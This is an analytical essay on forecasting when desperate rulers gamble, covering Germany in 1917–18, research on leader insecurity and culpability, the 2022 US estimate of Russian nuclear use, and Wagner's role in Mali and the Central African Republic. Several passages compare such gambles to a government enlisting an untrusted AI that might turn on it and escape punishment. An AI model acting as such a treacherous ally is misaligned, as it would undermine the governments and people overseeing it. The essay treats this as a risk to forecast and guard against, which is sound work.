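The Bolsheviks did turn on Germany after it had helped them. Their embassy in Berlin paid for revolutionary propaganda until the German government expelled the ambassador in November 1918, days before revolution reached the capital. Ludendorff wrote in his memoirs that Lenin's journey had been justified on military grounds, but that the government should have made sure Russia's fall did not drag Germany down too. The embassy probably made little difference to the German revolution, though. The sailors who began it wanted above all to end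 the war, and hunger and defeat would have given them reason enough to revolt.

Germany also kept the power to punish Lenin. When the Bolsheviks refused its peace terms in February 1918, the German army advanced again, and the Bolsheviks signed within two weeks. A government that enlists an AI may have no comparable way to punish it.

Germany's support for Lenin in 1917 is weak evidence that desperation leads rulers to accept treacherous help, because a train and some money cost very little and a ruler with good prospects might have done the same. It is better evidence that a government at war can help people who plan to overthrow it as long as both sides want the same thing for the next few months, a possibility that a forecaster might overlook.

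### The last offensive

By the end of 1917 about 1.27 million German soldiers had died. Herwig writes that early in 1918 strikes spread across the industrial cities and about four million civilians took to the streets. Hindenburg and Ludendorff refused to negotiate and prepared to break through in the west before American troops arrived in large numbers. Almost all the senior commanders thought of the attack as Germany's last card, the phrase Bethmann had used a year earlier about the submarines.

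Ludendorff had no clear plan for what would follow a breakthrough. He said his troops would punch a hole in the enemy line and the rest would take care of itself. He also left almost a million soldiers in the east to hold the land Germany had just taken from Russia. This is odd if he was staking everything on one attack, and suggests he still expected to keep his conquests. The first attack, Operation Michael, lasted from 21 March to 5 April, with 303,450 casualties.

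By June 1918 hungry German soldiers were breaking off attacks to eat captured food, and one in five reservists in Crown Prince Rupprecht's command failed to report for duty. The historian Wilhelm Deist estimated that between 760,000 and a million men were avoiding combat in the last two months of the war. Similar signs preceded the Afghan collapse, but in Germany they appeared after the leaders had gambled. An analyst who waited for soldiers to give up before looking for desperation among the leaders would have been months too late to warn of the offensive and more than a year too late to warn of the submarine campaign.

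On 1 October Ludendorff told his staff that continuing the war was senseless and demanded an immediate armistice. To avoid blame for the defeat, he wanted the Kaiser to bring Liberals and Social Democrats into the government so that they would have to make the peace. The new government asked President Woodrow Wilson for terms based on his Fourteen Points, which Ludendorff had not read. Hindenburg later testified that the home front had stabbed the army in the back.

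At the end of October, Admirals Scheer and Franz von Hipper planned one more gamble, sending the fleet out against the much stronger British navy for the sake of honour and the navy's future. The crews heard of the plan and, because they wanted to live, put out the fires in their boilers and mutinied. An automated fleet would have had no crew to stop the plan in this way.

On 9 November Ludendorff's successor asked 39 field commanders whether their men would still fight. Only one replied that the troops stood behind the Kaiser. Wilhelm II rejected suggestions that he die at the head of a regiment or go down with the fleet, and went into exile in the Netherlands, where he lived until 1941. Ludendorff fled to Sweden in disguise and wrote his memoirs. Hindenburg became president of Germany in 1925.

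These outcomes only partly support Goemans. The Kaiser lost power and went into exile, as the theory predicts for the ruler of a losing mixed regime. But the two generals, who had more say over the gambles, faced milder consequences. Nobody can be sure that they foresaw this in 1917, but Ludendorff's plan to pass on the blame shows that he was trying to limit the consequences for himself by the autumn of 1918.

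### Other explanations

Herwig emphasizes the constitution and war aims. Only the Kaiser could make peace, and for his government peace meant large annexations. This fits Goemans's theory well, because fear of the public helps explain why the annexations seemed necessary.

Distrust of the enemy is a more serious rival explanation. Reiter (2010) argues in *How Wars End* that governments pursue total victory when they do not believe the other side would keep a peace agreement, because an occupied or annexed enemy cannot break one. On this view, Germany's leaders might have fought for control of Belgium and eastern Europe even if they had felt safe at home. Hugenberg's advice about distracting the people suggests that security was not the only motive. Still, a general who feared another war in ten years could easily have wanted the same territory as an industrialist who feared a strike.

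Other historians point to the habits of the German army. *In Search of the 'German Way of Fighting'* (Neder 2019) reviews a long debate about German military culture and the army's special place in state and society. Isabel Hull's *Absolute Destruction* (2005) argues that the army's routines pushed it towards extreme measures that civilians were too weak to stop. Military culture explains the admirals' planned sortie better than Goemans's theory does, because a sea battle for honour could hardly have saved the Kaiser. But it doesn't explain Falkenhayn's advice in 1914 well, since the general wanted to negotiate and the civilian refused.

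Germany's enemies may also have left it little choice. Holger Afflerbach's *On a Knife Edge*, which Mulholland (2023) calls a reassessment of why the war went on for so long, argues that it could have ended in a draw. Jeremy Black, who thought the book poor, replied that this idea was hardly new and that Britain and France were determined to fight on after Russia collapsed. If the Allies would never have accepted a draw, Germany's leaders were choosing between a gamble and a real defeat, and there is less left for the theory of mixed regimes to explain.

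Germany in 1917 had a mixed regime, distrusted its enemies, gave its generals unusual power and faced opponents determined to win. Researchers can't tell from one country which of these mattered most, so they have studied large numbers of leaders.

### Insecure leaders start fewer crises

In *Peace through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders who were more likely to lose office started fewer conflicts, the opposite of what we would expect if threatened leaders like to gamble. Their data cover 1,505 leaders in 162 countries from 1919 to 1992. For every leader and year, they recorded whether the leader started an international crisis by threatening or using force, and whether he lost office. They had 7,776 observations after dropping records with missing values.

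A leader may start a crisis because he is about to lose office, but starting a crisis may also put him at risk of losing it. To separate these effects, Chiozza and Goemans used facts that they thought directly affected only the risk of losing office or only the chance of a crisis. For example, they used age because older leaders lose office more often, and assumed that it has no direct effect on starting a crisis. They predicted each leader's risk of losing office from facts like this, then tested whether the predicted risk was related to crises. They also predicted crises from facts such as a country's number of borders, and tested whether the predicted chance of a crisis was related to losing office.

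| Type of regime | Starts a crisis in a year: secure leader | Starts a crisis in a year: insecure leader | Loses office in a year: at peace | Loses office in a year: after a victory | Loses office in a year: after a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 0.8% | 6.8% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Mixed regime | 3.2% | 1.1% | 14.9% | 7.4% | 13.2% |
| Democracy | 2.8% | 0.9% | 16.8% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
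| Regime in turmoil | 5.1% | 1.8% | 17.0% | 8.7% | 15.0% |

Secure leaders were about three times as likely as insecure ones to start a crisis, even though insecure leaders had more need of a victory, which roughly halved a leader's chance of losing office. When the model allowed the results of earlier conflicts to affect the decision to start a new one, the estimated effect halved but remained statistically significant. The assumption about age is open to doubt, since older leaders may be more or less willing to take risks.

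Insecure leaders were also less likely to be the target of a crisis. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, suggest that other governments avoid confronting leaders who might welcome a fight.

Goemans thus helped to produce a result that seems to contradict his own theory, but much of the contradiction comes from what the data count. Chiozza and Goemans point out that deciding to continue a conflict is different from deciding to start one, and they recorded leaders who were already in a crisis as not starting one. Their data would have recorded Bethmann in 1917 and Ludendorff in 1918 the same way.

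A leader at peace has more to lose by gambling than one who is losing a war and whose people will punish him for any settlement. By these estimates, a mixed-regime ruler at peace has about an 85% chance of keeping office for the year. Starting a crisis would raise that to about 93% only if he won.

Chiozza and Goemans's study also contains few leaders as insecure as a ruler with a 5% chance of survival. Its most threatened group, democratic leaders in a continuing conflict when conditions also favoured a new one, had about an even chance of losing office within the year. Chiozza and Goemans explain that their method can't include a curved relationship between the risk of losing office and the risk of conflict, so it would not have detected a change of behaviour at the extreme. Goemans and Fey's model predicts such a curve, since its leaders gamble only once their prospects fall below a certain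 point. The finding that moderately worried leaders are cautious is therefore little evidence of how a ruler so close to losing power would behave.

### Losing office and paying for it

Chiozza and Goemans also count every loss of office the same way, whether a prime minister loses an election or a dictator dies in a coup. This matters for forecasting desperation because, as the table shows, democratic leaders run more than twice the autocrats' risk of losing office but usually return safely to private life.

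Alexandre Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), model bargaining between states and include how much leaders would suffer from losing office. In the model, leaders concede more readily when the result of a dispute has little effect on their hold on power and when losing power would not hurt them much. They found that the model predicted which kinds of non-democratic regime became involved in wars. It also offers a reason why democracies rarely fight each other, since neither leader has much to lose by conceding.

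In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans separated leaders by how they expected to lose power. Leaders who expected a coup or a revolt had much to gain from a conflict and little to lose, and they were the ones who fought, while those who could expect a regular exit, such as an election defeat, had little to gain. This narrows the earlier finding considerably, since insecurity makes a leader cautious if he will survive losing power but may make him reckless otherwise.

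International courts have changed that second calculation for some rulers. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, for crimes committed under his rule. It was the first time a former leader had been arrested abroad on such charges. Krcmaric used the arrest as a natural experiment. Before it, leaders responsible for atrocities were as likely as others to go into exile, and their civil wars lasted no longer. After it, they went into exile less often, and civil wars lasted longer while they were in power.

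One arrest is thin evidence for this conclusion, because other things changed for dictators at the end of the 1990s. But the direction of the effect matches the earlier calculation, in which a weak ruler without a safe exit accepted more than twice the risk of betrayal. It may still be right to prosecute dictators.

### Leaders who carry the blame

Goemans's theory sorts leaders by regime, but two leaders of the same country can behave very differently. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, looks instead at who is to blame for the war. She calls a leader culpable if he was in power when the war began, or if he took over during it and has a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Her data cover 396 leaders of 291 warring states in 85 wars, according to National Academies slides.

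Croco found that the public punishes culpable leaders who lose and is more forgiving of the others. Culpable leaders also achieve better results in war, so fighting on against the odds evidently succeeds often enough to be sensible for them. Croco (2015) argues in *Peace at What Price?* that this explains why some leaders stay in wars they are unlikely to win, and that researchers should look at individual leaders before grouping them by regime.

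The end of the First World War in the east fits her argument. Lenin had opposed the war from the start and had no political tie to the tsar who began it, so he could accept the terrible terms of Brest-Litovsk and blame others for them. In Germany, Ludendorff tried to bring in politicians who could be blamed instead of the army.

Prorok found the same pattern in civil wars between 1980 and 2010. Wars led by culpable leaders were less likely to end at any given time and more likely to end in total victory or total defeat, as one would expect if these leaders refuse to compromise.

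A leader can sometimes shift the blame without leaving office. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that replacing the foreign minister shortens wars that end in defeat, and suggest that the dismissal lets a leader concede with less political damage. They tested only the link with the length of the war, so it remains unclear whether the leader escapes punishment. A forecaster could read such a dismissal as a sign that a leader is preparing to settle, although Ludendorff's example shows that this may happen only after the gambles have failed.

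### Desperate armies and civilians

Research suggests that the circumstances of a war help cause attacks on civilians. Alexander Downes, in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), studied wars between states since the early nineteenth century. He found that governments mostly targeted civilians when the fighting had become a long and costly war of attrition, or when they wanted to annex land whose inhabitants they distrusted. In wars of attrition, they hoped to finally win or to save their own soldiers' lives.

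Democracies also attacked civilians in wars of attrition, and were if anything somewhat more likely to do so than other states. Downes's cases include Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which caused widespread hunger, and the German submarine campaign. By his account the two governments did similar things for similar reasons, although Goemans would put them in different categories.

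The theories can both be right, because they explain different choices. Attrition may be enough to make any government cruel. Blockading an enemy's food, for example, does a government little harm at home and does not bring in a powerful new enemy as long as no neutral country objects strongly enough. Fear of personal ruin makes a leader risk his whole country, as with the submarine campaign, which could lose Germany the war. Enlisting an untrusted AI looks to outsiders like the submarine campaign, but a government that thinks the risk is small would see it as more like the blockade. Secure democratic leaders in a long war might therefore do it too.

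### Which traits to watch

The best signs that a leader is likely to gamble are facts about the leader himself, and a forecaster can look most of them up. He is losing a war, or is stuck in one he has promised to win. He was in power when it started, or belongs to the circle that started it. He also has nowhere safe to go if he loses power. To judge this last point, a forecaster can check what happened to the country's earlier rulers, whether a court wants the leader for atrocities, and whether a foreign government would take him in and could be relied on to keep him.

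Regime type is easier to measure but less informative. Chiozza and Goemans counted a country as mixed if it scored between −6 and +6 on the Polity scale, a range that includes many governments that are not at war. The score also stays the same when the leader changes, even though replacing a culpable leader with an outsider is one of the clearest signs that a war may end. Time in office adds a little information. *Domestic institutions, leader tenure and the duration of civil war* found that longer-serving leaders fight longer civil wars, but it attributes this to their reputations, which let rebels predict their behavior, rather than to fear of punishment.

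No one has tested these traits together as a warning system, so their precision and recall are unknown. The studies compare averages, and a trait that lengthens wars on average can still raise many false alarms. Assad would have been a false alarm, since he had led his side from the start of the war and had good reason to fear a court, but he left because Russia was willing to take him. Ghani took office 13 years after the war began and had a helicopter ready to take him out. Giving most weight to whether a leader had a way out would have predicted both cases correctly, but it is easy to choose weights after the event.

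The same check on Germany would have flagged the Kaiser, who was on the throne when the war began and ruled through a mixed regime. It would have missed Ludendorff if the forecaster tracked only heads of state and government. Ludendorff's office gave him no constitutional say over war and peace, but in 1918 he decided both when to attack and when to give up.

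## Russia in autumn 2022: estimating the risk of nuclear use

In autumn 2022, as the Russian army retreated in Ukraine, American intelligence agencies estimated that if the retreat turned into a collapse, there was about a 50% chance that President Vladimir Putin would use a nuclear weapon. They had a few weeks to make this judgement while the fighting went on, whereas historians have had a century to work out why Germany's leaders gambled. Putin never used a nuclear weapon, but the United States and other governments had spent those weeks trying to stop him, so it is very hard to tell whether the estimate was good.

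### Putin's position at Kherson

In September Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv, in the north-east, and the Russians there fled, leaving their equipment behind. In the south Ukraine was closing in on Kherson, the only regional capital Russia had captured since it invaded that February. About 30,000 Russian soldiers held the area, with the wide Dnipro river behind them. The route to Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014, was on the other side of the river.

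On 21 September Putin promised to use "all available means" to protect Russian territory and said he was not bluffing, according to PolitiFact. Nine days later he declared that Kherson and three other Ukrainian regions belonged to Russia, which extended his threat to land that his army was about to lose.

In April 2022, CIA director William Burns had warned that military setbacks and "potential desperation" could lead Putin to use a tactical nuclear weapon, a small warhead meant for the battlefield, according to Axios' *CIA director* (2022). Researchers at SWP, a German foreign policy institute, judged nuclear use extremely unlikely unless NATO intervened directly or the Russian regime felt its existence was at stake. Burns and the SWP researchers roughly agreed on what would make Putin dangerous, but nobody knew how close he was to that point.

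### What the 50% meant

Several journalists later reported the estimate, attaching different conditions to it. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) describes alarm across the Biden administration, according to the Associated Press article *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, read the assessment "with dread" in late September. *Biden's Armageddon Moment* (Sanger, 2024) attributed the warning to the CIA, and Hennigan (2024) attributed it to US intelligence in general. A New York Times investigation (2025) linked it to a conversation American intelligence overheard in October.

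| Account | When the estimate changed | What would have made nuclear use about 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, on Woodward's book | Late September | Ukrainian forces surround 30,000 Russian troops at Kherson |
| Sanger | October | Ukraine destroys the Russian lines and looks ready to retake Crimea |
| Hennigan | Autumn | Ukraine breaks through and marches towards Crimea |
| The New York Times | October | Russian lines in the south collapse |

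The conditions were not equally likely. Ukraine might soon have surrounded the troops at Kherson, but to march on Crimea it would also have had to cross the Dnipro. In every account, the 50% applied only if something else happened first, so it was not an estimate of the overall chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon that autumn.

The agencies' earlier estimate of 5 to 10% and their later one of 50% may measure different things, so the risk may not have risen fivefold or more. The New York Times gives the earlier figure as the chance of nuclear use in Ukraine, without a condition, while the 50% figure is the chance if Russian forces in the south collapsed. Suppose the chance of a collapse was 15%, and the chance of nuclear use was 50% after a collapse and 1% without one. The overall risk would then be 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.01, or about 8%, so both estimates could have been right on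 the same day. If the chance of a collapse was 40%, the overall risk would be about 21%.

Sanger reported that nobody knew how to check the figure, because a decision to use nuclear weapons depends too much on emotion and accident. No country has used one in war since 1945, so the agencies had no base rate like those that coup forecasters use.

### The evidence for the estimate

Sciutto reports in *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine* that Biden's officials saw the loss of whole Russian units at Kherson as a "potential trigger" for nuclear use. They had also long believed that Russia would consider nuclear weapons if it faced a threat to its territory or to the state's existence. After Russia annexed the region, Putin might have seen the loss of Kherson as both.

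His public threats were weaker evidence, because there were so many of them. Voice of America, a US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that only the one in September and October 2022 was serious. He asks four questions about a threatening statement:

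- Did it come from, or have the backing of, the leader who can order a launch?
- Does it make a clear demand?
- Do the country's losses meet its own stated criteria for nuclear use?
- Would the leader have to act at once to remove the danger?

He then asks whether any military activity is secret, hard to detect and rare, whether it involves nuclear weapons, and whether it looks more like preparation for an attack than an effort to protect the weapons.

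If each of the 135 statements counts as an alarm, all were false alarms. Governments could have avoided almost all of them by applying Perkovich's questions. But his judgement that the autumn threat was serious depends partly on secret intelligence that officials have not described in detail, so it does not independently confirm the estimate.

The secret intelligence consisted mainly of intercepted conversations. According to Sanger, some were only chatter, but others involved units that would move or deploy nuclear weapons, and one of Russia's most senior commanders discussed the logistics of a battlefield detonation. The New York Times reported that General Sergei Surovikin, who led the Russian forces in Ukraine, talked about using tactical nuclear weapons to keep Ukraine from crossing the Dnipro.

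Bugos (2022), in *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*, reported that some American officials thought the conversations showed Russia was seriously considering a strike, while others saw no intent at that stage. Putin had not taken part. Generals plan for many things that their leaders never order, but a Russian general would take a risk by exploring this option without some sign that Putin wanted it.

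The United States never saw Russia move its nuclear forces in the way officials expected before an attack. One official told Sciutto that the United States might have missed Russia moving one or a few small weapons, and Perkovich has heard vague hints that US intelligence did pick up possible preparations. Even so, a nuclear strike is easier to watch for than the enlistment of an untrusted AI, because a ruler can give an AI control of drones without taking anything out of a guarded store.

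### Warnings and preparations

President Joe Biden sent Putin a message warning of "catastrophic consequences". On 6 October he told Democratic donors in New York that the world faced a direct nuclear threat for the first time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Secretary of State Blinken, Defence Secretary Austin and National Security Adviser Sullivan all called their Russian counterparts.

Lloyd Austin's call to the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, on 21 October was the bluntest of those journalists have described. According to Woodward, Austin said the Americans knew Russia was considering using tactical nuclear weapons. He said that if it did, the United States would reconsider its limits on military aid to Ukraine, and that China, India, Turkey and Israel would isolate Russia. Shoigu replied that he did not like being threatened.

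Two days later Shoigu called four NATO defence ministers to say that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. American officials feared that Russia was inventing a pretext for its own strike. The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the claim. Ukraine invited international inspectors, who visited three sites and found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

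The Americans also sought help from countries whose support Russia needed. They briefed the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, on the intelligence before he visited Beijing so that he could urge President Xi Jinping to speak out against nuclear use. Xi did so publicly in early November, though Sanger could not establish what he told Russia privately. India's defence minister told Moscow that nobody should use nuclear weapons.

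In case all this failed, the White House had a "Tiger Team" of experts, set up four days after the invasion, to plan responses to a nuclear attack. Hennigan reported that American officials rushed medical supplies and radiation equipment through Poland, and that the Energy Department sent equipment to collect debris, which scientists could use to trace a bomb's origin. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations, had a group assess each day what might make Russia use a nuclear weapon. Officials expected any American military response to be non-nuclear, perhaps an attack on the units that had fired the weapon.

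The estimate also complicated American policy towards Ukraine, because a Ukrainian victory might trigger a nuclear strike. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, called this "the nuclear paradox". According to The New York Times, American generals in Europe were urging the Ukrainians to advance, drive the Russians off the west bank of the Dnipro and seize their equipment, while Biden's advisers in Washington wondered whether to press the Ukrainians to slow down.

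### The withdrawal

On 27 October Putin said in a speech that Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. On 9 November Russia announced that it would leave Kherson, which Putin had declared part of Russia 40 days earlier, and its troops crossed the Dnipro over three nights, according to National Security Desk's *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026).

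Burns met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in Ankara on 14 November and warned him of the consequences of a nuclear strike. Naryshkin swore that Putin did not intend one.

Accounts of how the Russian troops escaped differ. The New York Times reports that Ukrainian units stopped whenever they met a small Russian rearguard because they suspected a larger force behind it, even when American satellite pictures showed only one or two tanks. Woodward says the United States made Ukraine let the Russians leave, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *USA forces AFU to allow 30,000-strong Russian group to quietly retreat* (2025). If Woodward is right, the Americans acted on the estimate by preventing the event it depended on.

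### Three explanations

The estimate may have been too high. On 1 October, senior American officials still thought the chance of a strike was low, and a Pentagon analysis had found few military benefits for Russia, according to the New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Putin's Nuclear Threats Stir Growing Alarm* (2022). On 18 October, Podvig (2022) argued in *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat* that a strike was not a threat, "at least not yet". Ukrainian forces were spread out and offered no good target, and the fallout could have landed on territory that Putin had just claimed. The agencies may have put too much weight on alarming conversations between men who could not order a strike.

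Many officials prefer the explanation that the warnings worked. The *NYT* reported that tension eased in late October after calls between American and Russian officials. One senior official told Sciutto that pressure from China and India may have affected Russian thinking, but conceded, "I can't demonstrate this positively". The dates limit how much each warning can explain. Austin's call came before Putin's speech of 27 October, but Xi's public statement came after it. Burns's meeting and the G20's declaration of 16 November that nuclear threats were "inadmissible" both came after Russia had announced its withdrawal.

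The third possibility is that Putin was less desperate than the Americans feared. He could leave Kherson, blame military necessity and remain president, since in Goemans's theory a dictator can usually stay in power after a modest defeat. The withdrawal is fairly good evidence that losing annexed land alone was not enough to make him use a nuclear weapon, despite the threat of 21 September, but it is weak evidence about what he would have done if Ukraine had captured 30,000 of his soldiers and then threatened Crimea.

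The explanations can also be combined. A leader who still has something to lose is easier to deter, so the warnings may have worked because Putin was not desperate.

### Why the outcome settles so little

Suppose one analyst put the overall risk of a nuclear strike that autumn at 2%, another put it at 20%, and an outsider considered them equally likely to be right. Even the second analyst thought there was an 80% chance of no strike, so when none came, the outsider's confidence in the first analyst should have risen only from 50% to 55% (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80)).

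If the second analyst says that the warnings cut the risk from 20% to 5%, the outsider's confidence in the first analyst should rise only to 51%. Acting on a warning removes most of the evidence about whether it was correct, and more effective action removes more of it. If the action works perfectly, the outcome is the same as if there had been no danger.

The outcome provides even less evidence about the 50% estimate, because Ukraine never surrounded the Russians or broke through to Crimea. If it had done either and no nuclear strike had followed, an outsider who had found the 50% estimate and a sceptic's estimate of, say, 5% equally credible would have raised their confidence in the sceptic only from 50% to 66%.

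*The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) reviewed the main theories of why countries do not use nuclear weapons, some based on costs and benefits and others on norms or institutions. Kühn concluded that, without verifiable evidence, all of them can explain Russia's behaviour to some degree. NBC Boston reported that Burns still thought in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk", but his view is not independent support for the warning, because he had seen the intelligence that produced it.

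Russian records could help estimate the risk, though they may stay closed for decades. American officials learned only in 1992 that the Soviet Union had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba during the 1962 crisis. Later research can also make a crisis look less dangerous. Perkovich cites Michael Gerson's study of the 1969 Soviet-Chinese border conflict, which found no evidence that Moscow had seriously considered a nuclear strike, despite its threats.

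Forecasters could make future warnings easier to judge by giving two estimates, one assuming governments do nothing and one assuming they act. Only one of these conditions can occur, but the gap between the estimates would show how much the forecasters had expected the response to help. They could also predict intermediate steps that outsiders can check, such as whether Russia would move warheads from storage within a month. In 2022 that check would have counted somewhat against the most alarming reading of the intercepts.

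A government that treats the 2022 warning as a false alarm may ignore the next one. If it instead credits its own threats with preventing a strike, it may rely on threats against a leader who is too desperate to be deterred by them.

### The Russian army since 2025

In 2026 some analysts again thought that the Russian army might break. The Bulwark's *What a Russian Army Collapse Might Look Like*, written after that year's Russian spring offensive failed, cites poor morale, trouble replacing losses and Ukrainian drones that hit supply vehicles 150 kilometres behind the front. It also notes that every prediction of the army's collapse has so far been wrong. These are signs of strain, not of soldiers giving up in growing numbers, which was the better warning in Afghanistan.

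*The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) argues that Russia's nuclear threats had lost much of their power by late 2025 because they no longer intimidated Donald Trump. This fits the view that the 2022 estimate was too high, but it is mostly evidence about how well the threats worked, not about how likely Russia was to carry them out. A leader whose threats stop working may give up on nuclear weapons, or he may decide that he has to use one to be believed.

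National Security Desk argued in June 2026 that Kherson had not been a sufficient test and that the risk had since grown, because a wider defeat could end Putin's rule. We cannot infer from the strain on his army in 2026 what he would have done in 2022, but it makes the third explanation more worrying. In 2022 he could withdraw his troops across the Dnipro and stay in power, and a collapse along the whole front might not leave him that option.

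## Mali and the Central African Republic: rulers who brought in foreign fighters

Because there are no known AI enlistments, forecasters can study the nearest well-documented behaviour, which is rulers inviting in powerful protectors they cannot control. President Faustin-Archange Touadéra of the Central African Republic brought in Wagner, a Russian private army led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, in 2018, and the officers who run Mali agreed to do the same in 2021.

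Wagner gave cautious rulers reason to doubt its loyalty in June 2023, when it mutinied against the Russian government, which had armed and paid it, and marched towards Moscow. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later, and Russia began moving Wagner's men into the Africa Corps, which answers to its defence ministry. Touadéra and the Malian junta kept their Russian fighters throughout.

### The Central African Republic

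Rebels overthrew President François Bozizé in 2013, and the civil war that followed left armed groups in control of most of the country outside the capital, Bangui. Touadéra took office as president in 2016, and France ended its military operation in the country that October. UN peacekeepers stayed, but their main task was to protect civilians rather than to defeat the president's enemies.

Wagner's fighters arrived in 2018 at Touadéra's request. According to AFP's *En Centrafrique, le groupe Wagner investit "les moindres espaces possibles"* (2026), they became his government's main security partners in return for lucrative gold and diamond contracts. They guarded the president and, as FPRI (2022) noted, trained the army and pro-government militias.

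The protection mattered most nearly three years later. In December 2020 a coalition of rebel groups advanced on Bangui, and in January 2021 it attacked the edge of the city. Wagner fighters and Rwandan soldiers helped to drive it back, and over the following year the government and its allies retook most of the main towns. The Rwandans and UN peacekeepers also helped to keep Touadéra in power, so nobody can say how much of his survival was due to Wagner. He is now in his third term. Armed groups still attack remote areas, including the border post of Am-Dafok on 30 June 2026.

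UN experts and human rights groups have accused Wagner's men of killing and torturing civilians they took for rebels. The group has also expanded far beyond its original job. AFP found it making water, beer and vodka and selling them well below its competitors' prices. In March 2023 security cameras filmed four masked men, dressed like Wagner mercenaries, throwing petrol bombs at a factory of the French-owned brewer that had held the alcohol monopoly. Drivers in Bangui stop to let Wagner's vehicles pass. Coșlea (2026), in *În interiorul ultimului bastion Wagner din Africa*, calls the group a state within a state.

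Touadéra has tried to limit his dependence. Moscow wanted the Africa Corps to replace Wagner, as it had elsewhere, and he resisted. The analyst Sergey Eledinov argues in allAfrica's *How Russia Lost the Ability to Leave the Central African Republic* (2026) that Touadéra has nothing against Russia but fears that direct Russian military command would be irreversible. He therefore seeks other partners to keep some room for manoeuvre. According to Africa Intelligence's *Wagner and Africa Corps figure out how to work together* (2026), the two Russian groups reached a compromise in September 2026 under which Wagner keeps its security and business contracts and the Africa Corps reduces its presence in Bangui.

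### Mali's deal

Mali's officers seized power in August 2020 and again in May 2021, the second time under Colonel Assimi Goïta. The state had been fighting Tuareg separatists and jihadists since 2012, and the strongest jihadist group was JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate. France had about 5,000 soldiers in the region and announced in mid-2021 that it would cut them to between 2,500 and 3,000. In September 2021, Mali's prime minister told the UN General Assembly that France was abandoning his country in mid-flight.

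The same month, four sources told Reuters that Mali would pay Wagner about 6 billion CFA francs ($10.8 million) a month (Euronews, 2021). Wagner would train soldiers and protect senior officials. Two sources expected at least 1,000 men, and two others expected fewer. The fee would come to about $130 million a year, and with 1,000 men, Mali would pay $10,800 a month for each. Reuters could not confirm the terms.

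France campaigned diplomatically against the deal, and its ministers warned that going ahead would put the French presence in question. This was a weak threat to officers who thought France was leaving anyway. The first Wagner fighters reached Bamako, the capital, in January 2022, according to The Sentry (2025), an investigative organisation. Outsiders therefore had about four months' warning, including a likely price and purpose, but could not prevent the invitation. French troops left Mali that August, and UN peacekeepers left at the junta's demand by the end of 2023, so Goïta had no other large foreign force to fall back on.

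### What the junta got

Mali's army and Wagner had an early success in November 2023, when they took Kidal, a northern town that separatists had held for most of the previous decade. But in July 2024 Tuareg rebels killed dozens of Wagner fighters near Tinzaouatène, on the Algerian border. Shinn (2025), in *The Wagner Group's Failure in Mali*, summarises The Sentry's finding that Wagner could not take control of the contested areas of the north and centre, and that its violence helped the jihadists recruit.

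Attacks on civilians increased after Wagner arrived. In the worst known case, the UN human rights office concluded that Malian troops and foreign fighters killed more than 500 people in the village of Moura over five days in March 2022.

The Russians also made the junta less united. According to Reuters' *Report spotlights tensions in Mali military over Wagner mercenaries* (2025), The Sentry found resentment of Wagner in both the army and the government. It found no sign that Wagner had obtained mining concessions. If Mali paid the reported fee in full for three and a half years, it spent about $450 million. In allAfrica's *900 Tankers Under Escort* (2026), the analyst Hassane Sissoko passes on a claim that Mali pays the Africa Corps, which took over from Wagner in 2025, in mining concessions and gold-refining deals. Both accounts could be right because they cover different forces, but the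 claim about the Africa Corps is second-hand.

Wagner announced in June 2025 that it was leaving Mali, saying it had accomplished its mission. The number of Russian fighters was to stay roughly the same, because many of the men had signed contracts with the Russian state. ADF Magazine's *Russian Mercenaries' Failure in Mali Sparks Resentment* (2025) quotes an estimate that as many as 80% of the Africa Corps are former Wagner men.

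The worst attack on the junta came on 25 April 2026. JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist group, struck five garrison towns at once, including Kati, near the capital. A suicide bomber killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, who had built the alliance with Russia. The intelligence chief was reportedly badly injured, and Goïta was silent for days, according to Chatham House's *Mali attacks show security cannot be delivered by military means alone* (2026). The suspects arrested included serving soldiers.

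BBC News' *Russian mercenaries to withdraw from Mali city after attacks* (2026) reported the FLA's claim that the Russians had agreed to withdraw from Kidal after two days of fighting. The Africa Corps later confirmed it had left. If the FLA's account is accurate, Goïta's protectors made their own arrangement with his enemies. The Russians and the army also left the northern camp of Tessalit within a week.

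Héni Nsaibia, an analyst at the conflict monitor ACLED, saw a partial collapse in the army's ranks. In ACLED's *Héni Nsaibia on fall of Kidal as a turning point* (2026), he also said that Russian forces had prevented a faster collapse of the army and the regime. That judgement is hard to test, but it fits what followed. Goïta relied even more on Moscow after the defeat and was still in power in mid-November, when he gave the army a transport plane and six helicopters.

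Goïta's position remains poor. JNIM has been blockading the fuel routes to Bamako since September 2025, and by some estimates it has destroyed more than 300 tankers. On 14 September 2026 more than 900 tankers reached the capital under military escort. Sissoko says the Africa Corps, with about 1,000 men, mainly guards convoys and the regime. That month it asked Goïta for a larger fuel allocation, according to Africa Intelligence's *Africa Corps letter calls on Assimi Goïta to provide greater resources* (2026), so it is competing for the fuel it helps to bring in.

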